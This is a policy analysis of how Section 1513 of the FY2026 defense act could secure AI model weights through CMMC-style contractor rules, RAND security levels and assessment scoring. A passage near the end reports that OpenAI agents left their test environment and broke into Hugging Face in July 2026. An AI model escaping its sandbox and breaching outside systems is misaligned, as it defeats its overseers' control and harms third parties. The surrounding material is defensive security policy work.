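Section 1513 became law on 18 December 2025. Its text is in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). It defines the covered technology as an AI or machine learning system "acquired by the Department of Defense", together with the components involved in developing and deploying it. It lists source code, model weights, details of methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and software used to evaluate the system's trustworthiness. The definition applies regardless of who owns the weights or whether the government supplied any information, which removes the main defect of the CUI trigger.

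The statute leaves the meaning of "acquired" open. The department may receive a copy of a model, or it may only pay to send questions to a model on the developer's servers. Congress probably meant to include the second arrangement, because the companies it bound include those that host covered AI, but the regulations will have to settle the question.

A company is bound if it has a contract or other agreement with the department under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm bulletin, suggests that the department's terms may become de facto standards for the wider market because it buys so much. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, from another law firm, predicts that the requirements will extend deep into the supply chain, whatever a company's size. The definition itself is narrower. A cloud company that stores the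 weights for a developer's commercial customers may have no agreement with the department covering that work, and the department could reach it only through the developer's contract.

Coverage also depends on whom the department chooses to buy from. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department left out Anthropic, with which it had fallen out over limits on military use of the company's Claude models. Section 1513 gives the department no authority over a developer that has no agreement with it, even if a foreign intelligence service wants that developer's weights.

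Congress listed seven subjects that the framework must cover:

- risks to and from the department's workforce, including insiders
- training in AI security
- supply chain risks such as counterfeit parts and poisoned data
- tampering by adversaries
- unintended exposure or theft of AI systems or data
- security management, including continuous monitoring and incident reporting
- an evaluation of commercial monitoring products

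Theft is on the list, but the only workforce listed is the department's own. The people best placed to copy a frontier model's weights are staff of the developer or its cloud providers. The list is not exhaustive, so the department can add these workers, and it would have to for the framework to address theft seriously.

The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems. The framework must give priority to those likely to interest attackers most, based on risk assessments and threat reporting. The highest level of protection must be "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work, command of military forces and classified information. That goes beyond CMMC, which covers only unclassified information. Congress set no threshold for "highly capable", such as a test score or an amount of computing power,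 so the department must decide which models qualify and update that decision as models improve.

The section also requires security in proportion to the danger of a system "being stolen or tampered with". That should keep the rules from covering models for which theft is no threat, such as those whose developers have published the weights, though someone might still tamper with the department's copy.

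The department must, "to the maximum extent feasible", draw on existing NIST security documents and build the framework as an extension of its current cybersecurity programs, including CMMC. Freshfields took this as a sign that Congress saw CMMC as the natural platform for AI security rules and that the program was unlikely to be abandoned. The July suspension has made that prediction less certain. CMMC still offers requirements, contract clauses and a scoring method, but a framework added to it today would rely on self-assessment, and Section 1513 does not mention outside auditors.

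CMMC also exempts off-the-shelf products. If the department carried this exemption over unchanged, it could leave out models that it buys in the same form as every other customer, and those models are the main reason to have the framework.

Congress told the department to fit the requirements, as far as practicable, to the particular technology and the company's task, so that a company that only hosts a model need not follow rules written for one that trains it. The secretary must also weigh any slowdown in AI development and deployment against the reduction in security risk. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the department to give speed a lot of weight, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January included the line "speed wins". They urge Congress to check that the department's analysis seriously considers dangers such as tampering.

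The memo is good evidence of the department's mood but weaker evidence of how it will judge theft, because fast adoption and tight control of weights do not always conflict. A soldier can query a model without having a copy of it. The two goals conflict more at the developer, where restrictions on who can handle weights may slow research.

### What has appeared since

The only firm deadline in Section 1513 was for a progress update to the congressional defense committees, which the department owed within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. Crowell & Moring point out that Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, though the framework must include a plan with timelines, resource needs and measures of progress. The department must also consult industry and academia.

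In July, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* noted that the June date had passed. No framework, progress update or draft rule appears to have become public by the end of November. The department could still have met its deadline by sending an update privately to the committees. A draft rule would be harder to miss, because the department would normally publish it for comment. If the AI requirements took as long as CMMC did, they would reach contracts in late 2031, by which time today's weights would have lost most of their value to a thief.

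Other provisions of the same act cover parts of the problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes Section 1512, which requires a security policy for the AI that the Defense Department uses. The department had to give Congress a review under that section by 31 August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 6601 is closer to the problem of weight theft. It directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, and it is not limited to what the Defense Department buys. However, the guidance is not binding unless it is written into a rule or a contract.

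Congress had not finished the fiscal 2027 defense act by late November, so the act had not changed Section 1513. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported. A 28 November newspaper column, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026), described the final version as still under negotiation.

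The proposals lawmakers have highlighted would leave the text of Section 1513 unchanged. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its bill lists security standards for AI agents and grants to help small companies pay for CMMC Level 2 certification, but no amendment to the section. The House bill includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a pilot of software for managing the security of AI data, which is listed in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). If such software can find where sensitive files are and who can open them, it could help developers keep track of weights. Negotiators may still add or drop provisions.

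Two other House proposals could affect how strictly the department applies Section 1513. One would speed up the security approval of AI models for the department's own platforms (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The other would limit which contract clauses apply to commercial products (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). A frontier model sold to the public might well count as a commercial product, so the AI requirements could need an exception to bind its developer.

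Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed basing coverage on contract size instead. Under their bill, made public in October, companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would tell the department who has access to their model weights, report a theft within 72 hours of discovering it, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. These reports would fill the gap that Section 1513 leaves around developers' own staff. But the bill's guidance is voluntary, so the department would learn about weak security without the company being required to fix it. A contract-size threshold is easy to apply, but it could miss a company that has a small contract and a very dangerous model.

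### One model in four places

A developer might run one model in its own data center, in two commercial clouds owned by other companies, and in a classified cloud for the government. All four hold the same weights, and a thief needs only one copy. The department could apply its rules to the government's copy alone. It could apply them to every copy of that model, including backups, and to the systems that control access to those copies, whoever owns the computers. Or it could apply them to everything the developer itself runs, including research on models the department has not bought.

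The table shows which thefts each scope would leave uncovered. "Covered" means that the security requirements would apply where the theft takes place, though they might not stop it.

| Theft | Government copy only | Every copy of that model | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy copies the weights from the classified cloud | Covered | Covered | Covered, because classified rules already apply |
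| An intruder copies them from the developer's data center | Open | Covered | Covered |
| A cloud company's administrator copies them from a commercial cloud | Open | Covered | Open, unless the rules also bind the cloud company |
| An employee takes a checkpoint saved during training | Open | Covered if checkpoints count as copies | Covered |
| An intruder takes a newer model that the department has not bought | Open | Open | Covered |
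| A rival imitates the model by collecting its answers | Open | Open | Open |

Covering only the government's copy would achieve very little, because the classified cloud is already the best protected of the four places. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of theft is 1 percent in the classified cloud and 5 percent in each of the other three places, and that thefts are independent. The chance that at least one copy is stolen during the year is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.95³, or about 15.1 percent. Making the classified cloud perfectly secure would lower it only to 14.3 percent, while reducing the risk in each of the other three places to 1 percent would lower it to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 percent.

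Real thefts are not independent in this way. One stolen administrator's password might open three of the four places, and a capable thief will look for the weakest, so strengthening the strongest place is even less useful. Covering the government's copy is meant to address real dangers to the department other than theft of the weights, by protecting the department's questions and stopping anyone from tampering with the model its staff rely on.

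Covering every copy of the model comes closest to how CMMC treats a drawing, since the duty to protect the file applies wherever it goes. Developers would need an inventory of copies, which careful ones should have anyway, and the rules would also apply to the commercial clouds. The newest model would still be exposed, because a developer typically tests a model internally for weeks or months before selling it. During that time, the rules would not cover the developer's most valuable weights because the department had not yet acquired them.

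A company-wide rule would protect the unreleased model, but it would also require effort to secure payroll, marketing and thousands of laptops that never come near the weights. CMMC avoids this for machine shops, and the complaints about excessive CUI marking show how people react when they have to protect things that don't need it. The department would also be using a purchase to regulate work it had not bought, which the Trump administration is unlikely to favor. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, another opinion article, points out that Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, explicitly rejects the idea that AI security requires a new licensing regime.

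Section 1513 can support either of the two narrower scopes. The argument for covering only the government's copy relies on the framework's stated purpose, which is to reduce risks to the department from using AI, and on the instruction to tailor requirements narrowly. The argument for covering every copy is that Congress defined the weights as covered without distinguishing between copies, and told the department to match security to the danger of theft, which is the same whichever server the thief copies from. The second argument is better, especially for the most capable models, where protection like that of a national security system makes little sense if it covers only one of four copies. But the department will write the rule, and its record since July suggests that it will prefer the cheaper reading unless Congress objects.

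The text gives much less support for covering a model that the department has not bought. A designer free to change the rules could include every copy of a covered model and any model in development that the developer expects to be at least as capable. The rules would then protect the weights from the time they become worth stealing, while still excluding the payroll computers. The developer would have to judge a model's capability before training finished and would sometimes be wrong, but this approach would still leave fewer valuable weights unprotected than a rule that applies only after the department signs a contract.

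## Setting security levels that match who might steal the weights

Rules for protecting model weights have to specify how much security the covered copies need. CMMC sets the level by the information a contractor will hold. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, instead defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system at each level should withstand. An SL1 system can probably stop amateurs, and an SL5 system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

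### Grading the information or the attacker

Grading contractors by the information they hold is easy, because an official only has to know what a file contains. The grade also reflects how much harm a loss would do. But it gives a contractor little idea of which attacks to prepare for. Two machine shops with equally sensitive drawings must meet the same 110 requirements, even if a foreign intelligence service is interested in only one of them. CMMC takes the attacker into account only at Level 3, and whether a contractor is placed there still depends on the program its information belongs to.

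The attacker's identity matters more for weights, because one theft gives the thief the complete product. The same file could attract an amateur, a criminal group and an intelligence agency, and measures that stop the criminals may barely slow the agency.

Grading by attacker is hard in practice because an assessor can check whether a company has installed particular measures but cannot observe whether it would withstand an intelligence agency. RAND therefore gave each level a benchmark listing the measures its experts regarded as the minimum. A company could adopt every measure on the list and still have its weights stolen. RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and leaves open which models need which level.

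### How RAND built the levels

Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, experts on insider threats and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies. They sorted attackers into five categories by money, skill, staff and existing access. Attackers in each category can do everything that those in weaker categories can.

The team then compiled 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and looked for real cases of each. They kept a method without a public case only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several said they knew of undisclosed cases.

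Next, the experts scored how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with SL1 security. RAND assigned the defense against each method to the lowest security level whose category of attacker had a score above 1 for that method. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the three weakest categories but feasible for states, so the defenses against them appear only at SL4 or SL5. RAND adjusted the lists of defenses in further rounds with the experts, partly so that defenses would overlap in case one failed.

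Each score describes a single operation, but a determined state can try more than once. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). RAND also thought its scores might be too low, because states hide their best methods and many of their intrusions stay undiscovered for years.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but agreed less about each higher level. Some thought SL3's measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A certification could therefore copy RAND's lower levels with some confidence, but the upper levels are informed guesses about attacks that few people outside intelligence agencies have seen.

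### What each level requires

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also needs everything in SL1 and SL2. The table gives a selection of the measures.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls and an access log for the weights; multifactor authentication; regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers; physical security keys for logging in; logs that nobody can edit; an outside penetration test |
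| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies; no direct reading of the weights by staff; approval by two people for sensitive changes; two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Weights on physically separate systems; hardware limits on outgoing data; protection of the weights while the model runs; four independent layers |
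| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that cannot output the weights; nobody alone with the system; eight independent layers |

The biggest change in how a developer's staff work comes at SL3. RAND left insiders out of SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3 nobody may read the weights directly, since anyone who can read the file can copy it. Most staff use software that accepts a question or a training instruction and returns only a limited result. Researchers who need to run their own code use an environment that allows little outgoing data, or an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND suggests at most 100 people with rationed access, 50 with access to the isolated network and 20 who can make copies. Some of its experts wanted to cut access to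 the low tens of people, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

The allowance for outgoing data works because frontier models are so large. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take out 1 gigabyte a month, so one dishonest researcher would need 1,000 months to remove a 1-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model. A compressed or partial copy may work nearly as well, though, so RAND advises assuming that the useful part is a tenth of the full size or less. One researcher would need just over eight years to remove 100 gigabytes, but 50 acting together would need only two months, so the number of accounts matters as much as the size of the allowance.

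RAND's figures are also not quite consistent. Fifty such allowances add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of this model, but RAND suggests holding total output from such an environment to less than 1 percent a year. Anyone who turned the examples into a rule would have to resolve the inconsistency.

At SL4, hardware caps the total amount of data that can leave the protected environment over a network. RAND tentatively suggests a cap of 5 percent of the weights' size per year, which is 50 gigabytes for the same model. A cap that low could make it hard to sell access to the model. At about four bytes per token (word fragment), a commercial service that produced a billion tokens a day would send out roughly 4 gigabytes of text daily and use up the year's allowance in less than two weeks. The developer could spread its customers over many separately capped environments or raise the cap,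 with some loss of protection. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output. Some called them an extremely useful safeguard that need not disturb legitimate use, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. It listed only measures that didn't need novel research, but several would need engineering work before a developer could buy or install them.

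### From benchmarks to standards

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began drafting a standard for the highest level, SL5. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025 whose technical track of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier developers. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

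The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the federal government's main catalog of security controls. An overlay lists only what to add to or change in a set of controls for a particular purpose, so a company that already follows the catalog can see what is new. The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

In this design the developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the systems that handle the weights directly are kept in "weight enclaves" and run only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on bandwidth keeps the weights from leaving even if other defenses fail. Each enclave occupies a single building. Any transfer above the limit must go on encrypted storage devices, which may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Staff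 fall into five tiers with increasingly deep vetting, and the most protected areas require two people at a time.

The design avoids RAND's hardest problem, which is protecting a model connected to the internet from a determined state. The draft is mainly for a developer that is close to automating AI research, and the group argues that such a company would get more value from using its models internally than from selling access to them. That may be true of a developer's newest model, but a model that the Defense Department buys has to answer questions from outside the developer's network. RAND suggested protecting such models with tamper-proof hardware that would hold the weights and release only answers, but it knew of no existing version.

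Current chips are another obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues note that the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which shield a model while it runs, still depend on the host computer's processor, and that commercial chip makers do not promise their chips will withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to design into a chip, so developers would have to press chip makers for them well before they are needed. The group is also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo goes further and calls for a national effort to reach the top level.

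NIST is writing overlays on the same catalog for a much wider audience. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes five planned overlays, one of them for AI developers, and lists model weights among the components to protect. The project got its current name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST had hoped to issue the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which ended that September. By 2 December it had posted a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no public draft.

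NIST's (2026) outline assumes an AI system of "moderate impact", a federal category for systems whose failure would do serious but not severe or catastrophic harm, and begins from the catalog's matching set of controls. NIST derived SP 800-171 from the moderate set too, so this overlay would start at a modest level, about that of CMMC Level 2. The overlay for developers could start higher. Organizations do not have to use any of the overlays, but Section 1513 directs the Defense Department to build on NIST's documents, so the overlays could end up in contracts.

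The techniques behind a model are also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same method to them and finds 44 ways to steal them. Limiting outgoing data does little to protect them, because an employee can pass on an important technique in a short conversation. A certificate for weight security would therefore be little evidence of how well a company keeps its techniques secret.

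### What CMMC covers and what it lacks

RAND's SL3 benchmark includes the 110 requirements of CMMC Level 2, which come from NIST SP 800-171, and the Level 3 measures, which the department had not finalized when RAND published its report. These are two of about 40 entries in the SL3 list, and SL3 also requires everything in SL1 and SL2, so a contractor that meets both still has much more to do to reach SL3.

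The table compares the schemes on the protections that matter most for weights. It treats the weights as though they were CUI, since otherwise CMMC would not apply to them.

| Protection | CMMC Level 2 | Added at CMMC Level 3 | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Control of where CUI may go; monitoring of outgoing traffic | Secure tools for transfers between networks with different security rules | SL3: data allowances for staff who run their own code. SL4: a hardware cap on all connections |
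| Few, hardened access paths | Each user gets only the access the job requires | Company-owned or company-issued devices only; physical or logical isolation of systems | SL3: no direct reading of the weights. SL4: special-purpose hardware at every connection |
| Protection while in use | Encryption in transit and protection in storage only | Nothing further | SL4: chips that keep the weights encrypted outside a protected area |
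| Hardware supply chain | Very little | A plan for supply chain risks, updated at least yearly | SL3: hardware only from suppliers the company has reviewed. SL4: audits of the code in all hardware |
| Insiders | Screening before access; training to spot warning signs; activity logs | Protection of systems if damaging information emerges about someone with access | SL3: screening every six months and approval by several people for copying. SL5: nobody works alone |

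CMMC is strongest in ordinary defense against hackers, where Level 3 goes beyond RAND's SL2 in places. The Code of Federal Regulations requires Level 3 contractors to keep an automated, up-to-date inventory of their equipment, quarantine or remove unauthorized components, and have an incident response team that can deploy within 24 hours. A frontier developer would need all of this anyway. But CMMC doesn't cap the volume of outgoing data or require protection for a file while a computer is using it.

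These gaps make sense for drawings. A drawing might be 5 megabytes, so a cap on outgoing data low enough to keep it in would also stop ordinary email. A 1-terabyte model is 200,000 times larger, so a cap that staff would hardly notice could delay a thief for years. RAND warns that such caps might stop working if much smaller models became dangerous.

The department created some of the other gaps by putting only 24 of the 35 enhanced requirements in NIST SP 800-172 into Level 3. The 11 it left out include two-person approval for critical operations, deeper staff screening, continuous monitoring for suspicious behavior, and decoys to mislead intruders. All four have counterparts in RAND's SL3. A designer could add them from NIST SP 800-172, which federal agencies already use, and write new requirements only for controlling outgoing data, limiting direct access to weights, and protecting weights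 while they are in use.

### An employee with access to storage

Suppose a frontier developer employs a storage engineer who maintains the servers that hold the weights. The company has approved the engineer's access to the files, so the engineer does not need to break in.

At CMMC Level 2, the company would have screened the engineer before granting access and trained other staff to notice warning signs. Limiting each account to what the job requires doesn't help, because the engineer's job requires access to the weights. The company must log what the account does, control the use of removable storage and monitor outgoing traffic, so it might catch a very large transfer if someone sees the alert in time. It must also divide duties so that one person cannot easily do harm alone, but it decides which duties to divide. A company could reasonably conclude that it had met every requirement while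 the engineer could still copy the weights.

Level 3's round-the-clock monitoring and threat hunting improve the chance of catching the engineer. Level 3 also requires the company to protect its systems if it learns something troubling about an employee with access. But the company still doesn't have to require a second person's approval before someone copies the weights.

RAND's SL2 would not do much better, because it does not cover insiders. The company would keep the weights on servers, log each use and search for unauthorized copies, but the engineer could still read the file.

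At SL3 the engineer can no longer read the weights and manages the storage through tools that do not reveal them. Making a full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, and the company screens staff with access every six months. At SL4 the hardware cap would delay even someone who got past those controls, and changes to the software that controls access must wait at least 24 hours so that colleagues can object. At SL5 nobody works with the system alone.

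CMMC relies mainly on detecting employees who misuse their access, whereas RAND recommends removing that access from SL3 upward. RAND's approach is better for weights because a developer cannot recover a stolen copy after an investigation. RAND counts one, arguably two, cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cites leaks at Meta and Mistral. Both involved outsiders who had received the weights legitimately. Meta had shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers before a copy appeared online in 2023, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

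### What level a certified contractor would reach

A Level 2 contractor would probably fall between SL1 and SL2 for protecting weights. A Level 3 contractor would be at about SL2, with a good part of SL3 in place. Neither RAND nor the Defense Department has published such a conversion, so these estimates rely on comparing CMMC's requirements with RAND's.

Level 2 includes most of the ordinary measures in SL2, such as encryption, logging and multifactor authentication, but not the outside penetration test that RAND requires before a company treats its system as secure. Level 3 does require penetration tests, but the company's own experts may run them. *CMMC Level 3* (2024), a bulletin from the law firm McDermott, explains that a Level 3 contractor starts from a perfect Level 2 score with no unresolved items. It should therefore have fewer basic weaknesses.

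There is strong evidence that neither contractor reaches SL3. RAND stresses that the ways of stealing weights are largely independent, so good defenses against hackers do not make up for weak controls on employees. Without a ban on reading the weights directly, the storage engineer can still take the file. This is a lower level of security than CMMC Level 3's focus on advanced persistent threats might suggest, but RAND expected the Level 3 measures to be useful against persistent attackers that are not states.

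The lower end of the estimate is less certain. Two companies with the same CMMC status can differ a good deal because many requirements leave the details to them. Since July, a Level 2 status may also rest only on the company's own assessment. The estimate is probably right to within one level, and it applies only to the systems the contractor included in its assessment.

Both schemes have limits that a higher level would not remove. Distillation would still be possible, although RAND's SL3 includes blocking customers who appear to be attempting it. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving AI model as a kind of insider, but their first draft has no measures designed for that threat. Such misbehavior has already occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

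### What developers claim and what the EU asks

Frontier developers also describe their security in terms of attackers. Anthropic introduced its "ASL-3" protections in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4. It said it had more than 100 security controls, including limits on data leaving the systems that hold the weights and a requirement that two people authorize access to them. The policy then in force aimed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees. It excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people with continuing access to the systems that process the weights, and state programs that single out the company. The storage engineer would have been such an insider, so the protections Anthropic claimed in 2025 fell short of RAND's SL3 on insiders, the point where CMMC is weakest.

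Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, recommending security in line with SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that sharply accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set out practices such as layered defenses and independent security audits for models rated "High", without naming a RAND level.

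Outsiders can verify little of what the companies say about themselves. The documents also mix goals with achievements, so a recommendation of SL4 for a future model does not mean that the company has SL4 today. Staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 Task Force's work, which indicates interest in the top level, but the group's target of 2028 or 2029 suggests that no developer is close to it.

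The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to a common rule. It is voluntary, and companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outside attackers. RAND assigns roughly the same group to SL3.

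An appendix lists measures that signatories should adopt or replace with others that achieve the same purpose:

- a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- encryption, including protection of the weights while the model runs
- a small number of people with direct access, and reviews of who has it at least every six months
- background checks on people who could get access
- regular security reviews by independent outsiders

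The code therefore covers several gaps in CMMC, especially direct access to weights and their protection while in use. Its requirements are looser than RAND's, with no fixed limit on how many people may have access or how much data may leave. Companies set their own security goals, and a company with a weak goal could meet it with weak measures, so the code's effectiveness depends heavily on whether the European Commission challenges those goals.

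### Matching the level to the model

A designer could combine the two ways of grading. An assessment of what the model can do would indicate who would want it and how much harm they could cause, which would determine the RAND level. A fixed list of requirements, like CMMC's, would then set out what the developer must install and what the assessor must check. Many of RAND's measures need more precise wording to be checked this way. An assessor can count the people who can copy the weights, but would struggle to judge whether decoys are "effective" or whether an outside testing team is "elite".

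The 134 requirements of CMMC Level 3, with additions to bring them up to SL3, would make a reasonable minimum for any model worth stealing. The argument for stopping at SL3 is that it is the highest level a developer could plausibly reach soon while still selling its models widely. The objection is that states are among the most likely thieves of the best models, and RAND does not expect SL3 to stop them.

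Congress appears to want more for the most capable systems, since Section 1513 calls for its highest level of protection to be similar to that of national security systems. RAND places compliance with the government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services at SL4, and protection equivalent to that for the most closely held classified information at SL5. The highest tier under Section 1513 would therefore probably fall between SL4 and SL5. Those levels involve new buildings and hardware, and some of the measures would take years to put in place. If the department waits until a model is dangerous enough to need that tier, the developer cannot comply in time, so the rule would have to set the level for models that developers expect to build.

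A model's required security level should also be able to fall. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. A similar clause would let a developer stop guarding old weights once they offer a thief nothing new, and put that effort into protecting its newer models.

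## Carrying out and scoring an assessment

To determine whether a company has reached a chosen security level, CMMC breaks its requirements into small statements that an assessor can check, then combines the results into one score. The checking method would work for model weights with new statements, but the score would need replacing because a company can score well while leaving a gap that is enough for a thief to steal the weights.

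### From the security plan to the database

The machine shop that keeps its landing-gear drawings on a separate network of a dozen machines has to write a system security plan before an assessment. Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026), a law firm bulletin, explains that the plan describes a system's boundaries, operating environment and connections to other systems, and how the company meets each requirement. The assessor works from this plan, and if the shop has no up-to-date plan, the assessment ends without a score.

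Most of the 110 requirements are too broad to check directly, so a companion document, NIST SP 800-171A, splits them into 320 assessment objectives. For example, the requirement to limit access to authorized users, the programs acting for them, and authorized devices has six objectives. Three are met if the company has identified those users, programs and devices, and the other three are met if the system limits access to them.

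An assessor can examine documents, interview staff or run tests. At the shop, the assessor might read the list of approved accounts, ask the administrator what she does when an engineer leaves, and then try to log in with a departed engineer's account. The list may be out of date, and the administrator may describe what ought to happen rather than what does. The login test is hardest to fake, but it covers only one account.

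The Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Scoring Methodology* counts a requirement as met only if every applicable objective is satisfied, so a company that satisfies five of the six access objectives fails the whole requirement. Drafts and unapproved policies do not count as evidence. But an objective that does not apply counts as met, and so does a lasting exception that the company describes in its security plan. A temporary deficiency also counts as met if the company has a plan to correct it and is making progress, so a company with a perfect score can still have some known weaknesses.

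If the assessor finds a requirement unmet, the company can submit more evidence until ten business days after the active assessment ends, as long as the assessor has not yet delivered the report.

Companies that assess themselves must follow the same procedure, but the government learns much less from them. They enter the date, scope and total score in the Supplier Performance Risk System, the department's supplier database, and note whether they have a remediation plan. A contracting officer might see a score of 105 out of 110 without learning why the company lost five points. An outside assessor (C3PAO) must upload the result for every objective, along with the assessors' names, to a separate government system, which sends the results to the supplier database.

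The outside assessor also uploads a hash of each evidence file, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits the file. All companies at Level 2 must keep their evidence for six years, but only those with an outside assessment must hash it. This makes it harder to detect whether a company that assessed itself later changed its evidence.

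The senior official's yearly affirmation also goes into the supplier database. The department can send its own assessors during the three years between assessments, and their findings override the company's existing status.

### How the points add up

Contractors have scored themselves on the same 110-point scale since November 2020, according to McDermott's *CMMC Level 2*. The older method had no universal passing score, according to Legal 500, so a company could post a poor score without failing. CMMC added a minimum score and restricted which requirements a company may leave unmet.

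A company starts at 110 and loses points for each unmet requirement. The table shows how many requirements carry each deduction, counted from the lists in the regulation.

| Points lost | Number of requirements | Effect of leaving one unmet | Can it stay open at first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Could lead to serious intrusion or theft of CUI | No |
| 3 | 14 | Specific and confined | No |
| 3 or 5 | 2 (multifactor authentication and encryption) | Depends on how much the company has done | Only if it uses encryption that lacks government validation |
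| 1 | 51 | Limited or indirect | Yes, except for five |
| No score possible | 1 (the security plan) | The assessment cannot finish | No |

A company that had a security plan but failed every other requirement would lose 210 + 42 + 10 + 51 = 313 points and score −203, the lowest possible score.

The five one-point requirements that cannot stay open cover outside connections, information posted publicly, escorting visitors, logging physical access, and managing keys and other access devices. All five are also in Level 1, which does not allow open items.

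A company that meets every requirement gets final status. Conditional status, which also lets a company win contracts, requires a score of at least 80 percent, or 88 points, and a remediation plan containing only permitted items. The company then has 180 days to fix those items and pass a second assessment that checks only them. If it misses the deadline, its conditional status expires, and it cannot win new contracts requiring that status until it earns a new one.

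A company that fails one 5-point requirement, two 3-point requirements and four 1-point requirements scores 110 − 5 − 6 − 4 = 95, well above the minimum. It still fails the assessment, because the 5-point requirement cannot stay open. At least one of the 3-point requirements cannot either, since unvalidated encryption is the only 3-point item that may stay open. If the company fixed the three larger items, it would score 106 and could get conditional status, provided the other four were allowed to stay open.

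A company that fails ten permitted 1-point requirements scores 100 and gets conditional status. It could fail up to 22 of them and still qualify with a score of 88. But a company that failed only the requirement to escort visitors would score 109 and get no status, because that requirement is not one of the permitted ones.

These results are consistent because passing depends mostly on whether a company meets the mandatory requirements. The total score mainly limits how many smaller failures it may have. Level 3 works the same way, but each of its 24 additional requirements is worth one point. A company must meet at least 20 of them, including seven that cannot be left for later.

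### What companies claimed and what assessors found

DefenseScoop (2026) reported that LOGZONE, a defense contractor in Huntsville, Alabama, gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021, and that the department's own assessors (DIBCAC) later scored it at −170. The law firm Sidley (2026) dates the government's assessment to February 2024.

The gap is 280 points on a scale that spans 313. Under the point values in the table, a company must fail at least 76 of the 110 requirements to lose 280 points. Some of the gap could reflect a real decline over the 28 months between the two scores, but for decline to explain all of it, LOGZONE would have had to abandon more than two thirds of the requirements. The Justice Department alleged that the company billed the Navy on two contracts without controls whose absence could expose sensitive defense information. LOGZONE paid $507,144 in June 2026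 without admitting liability.

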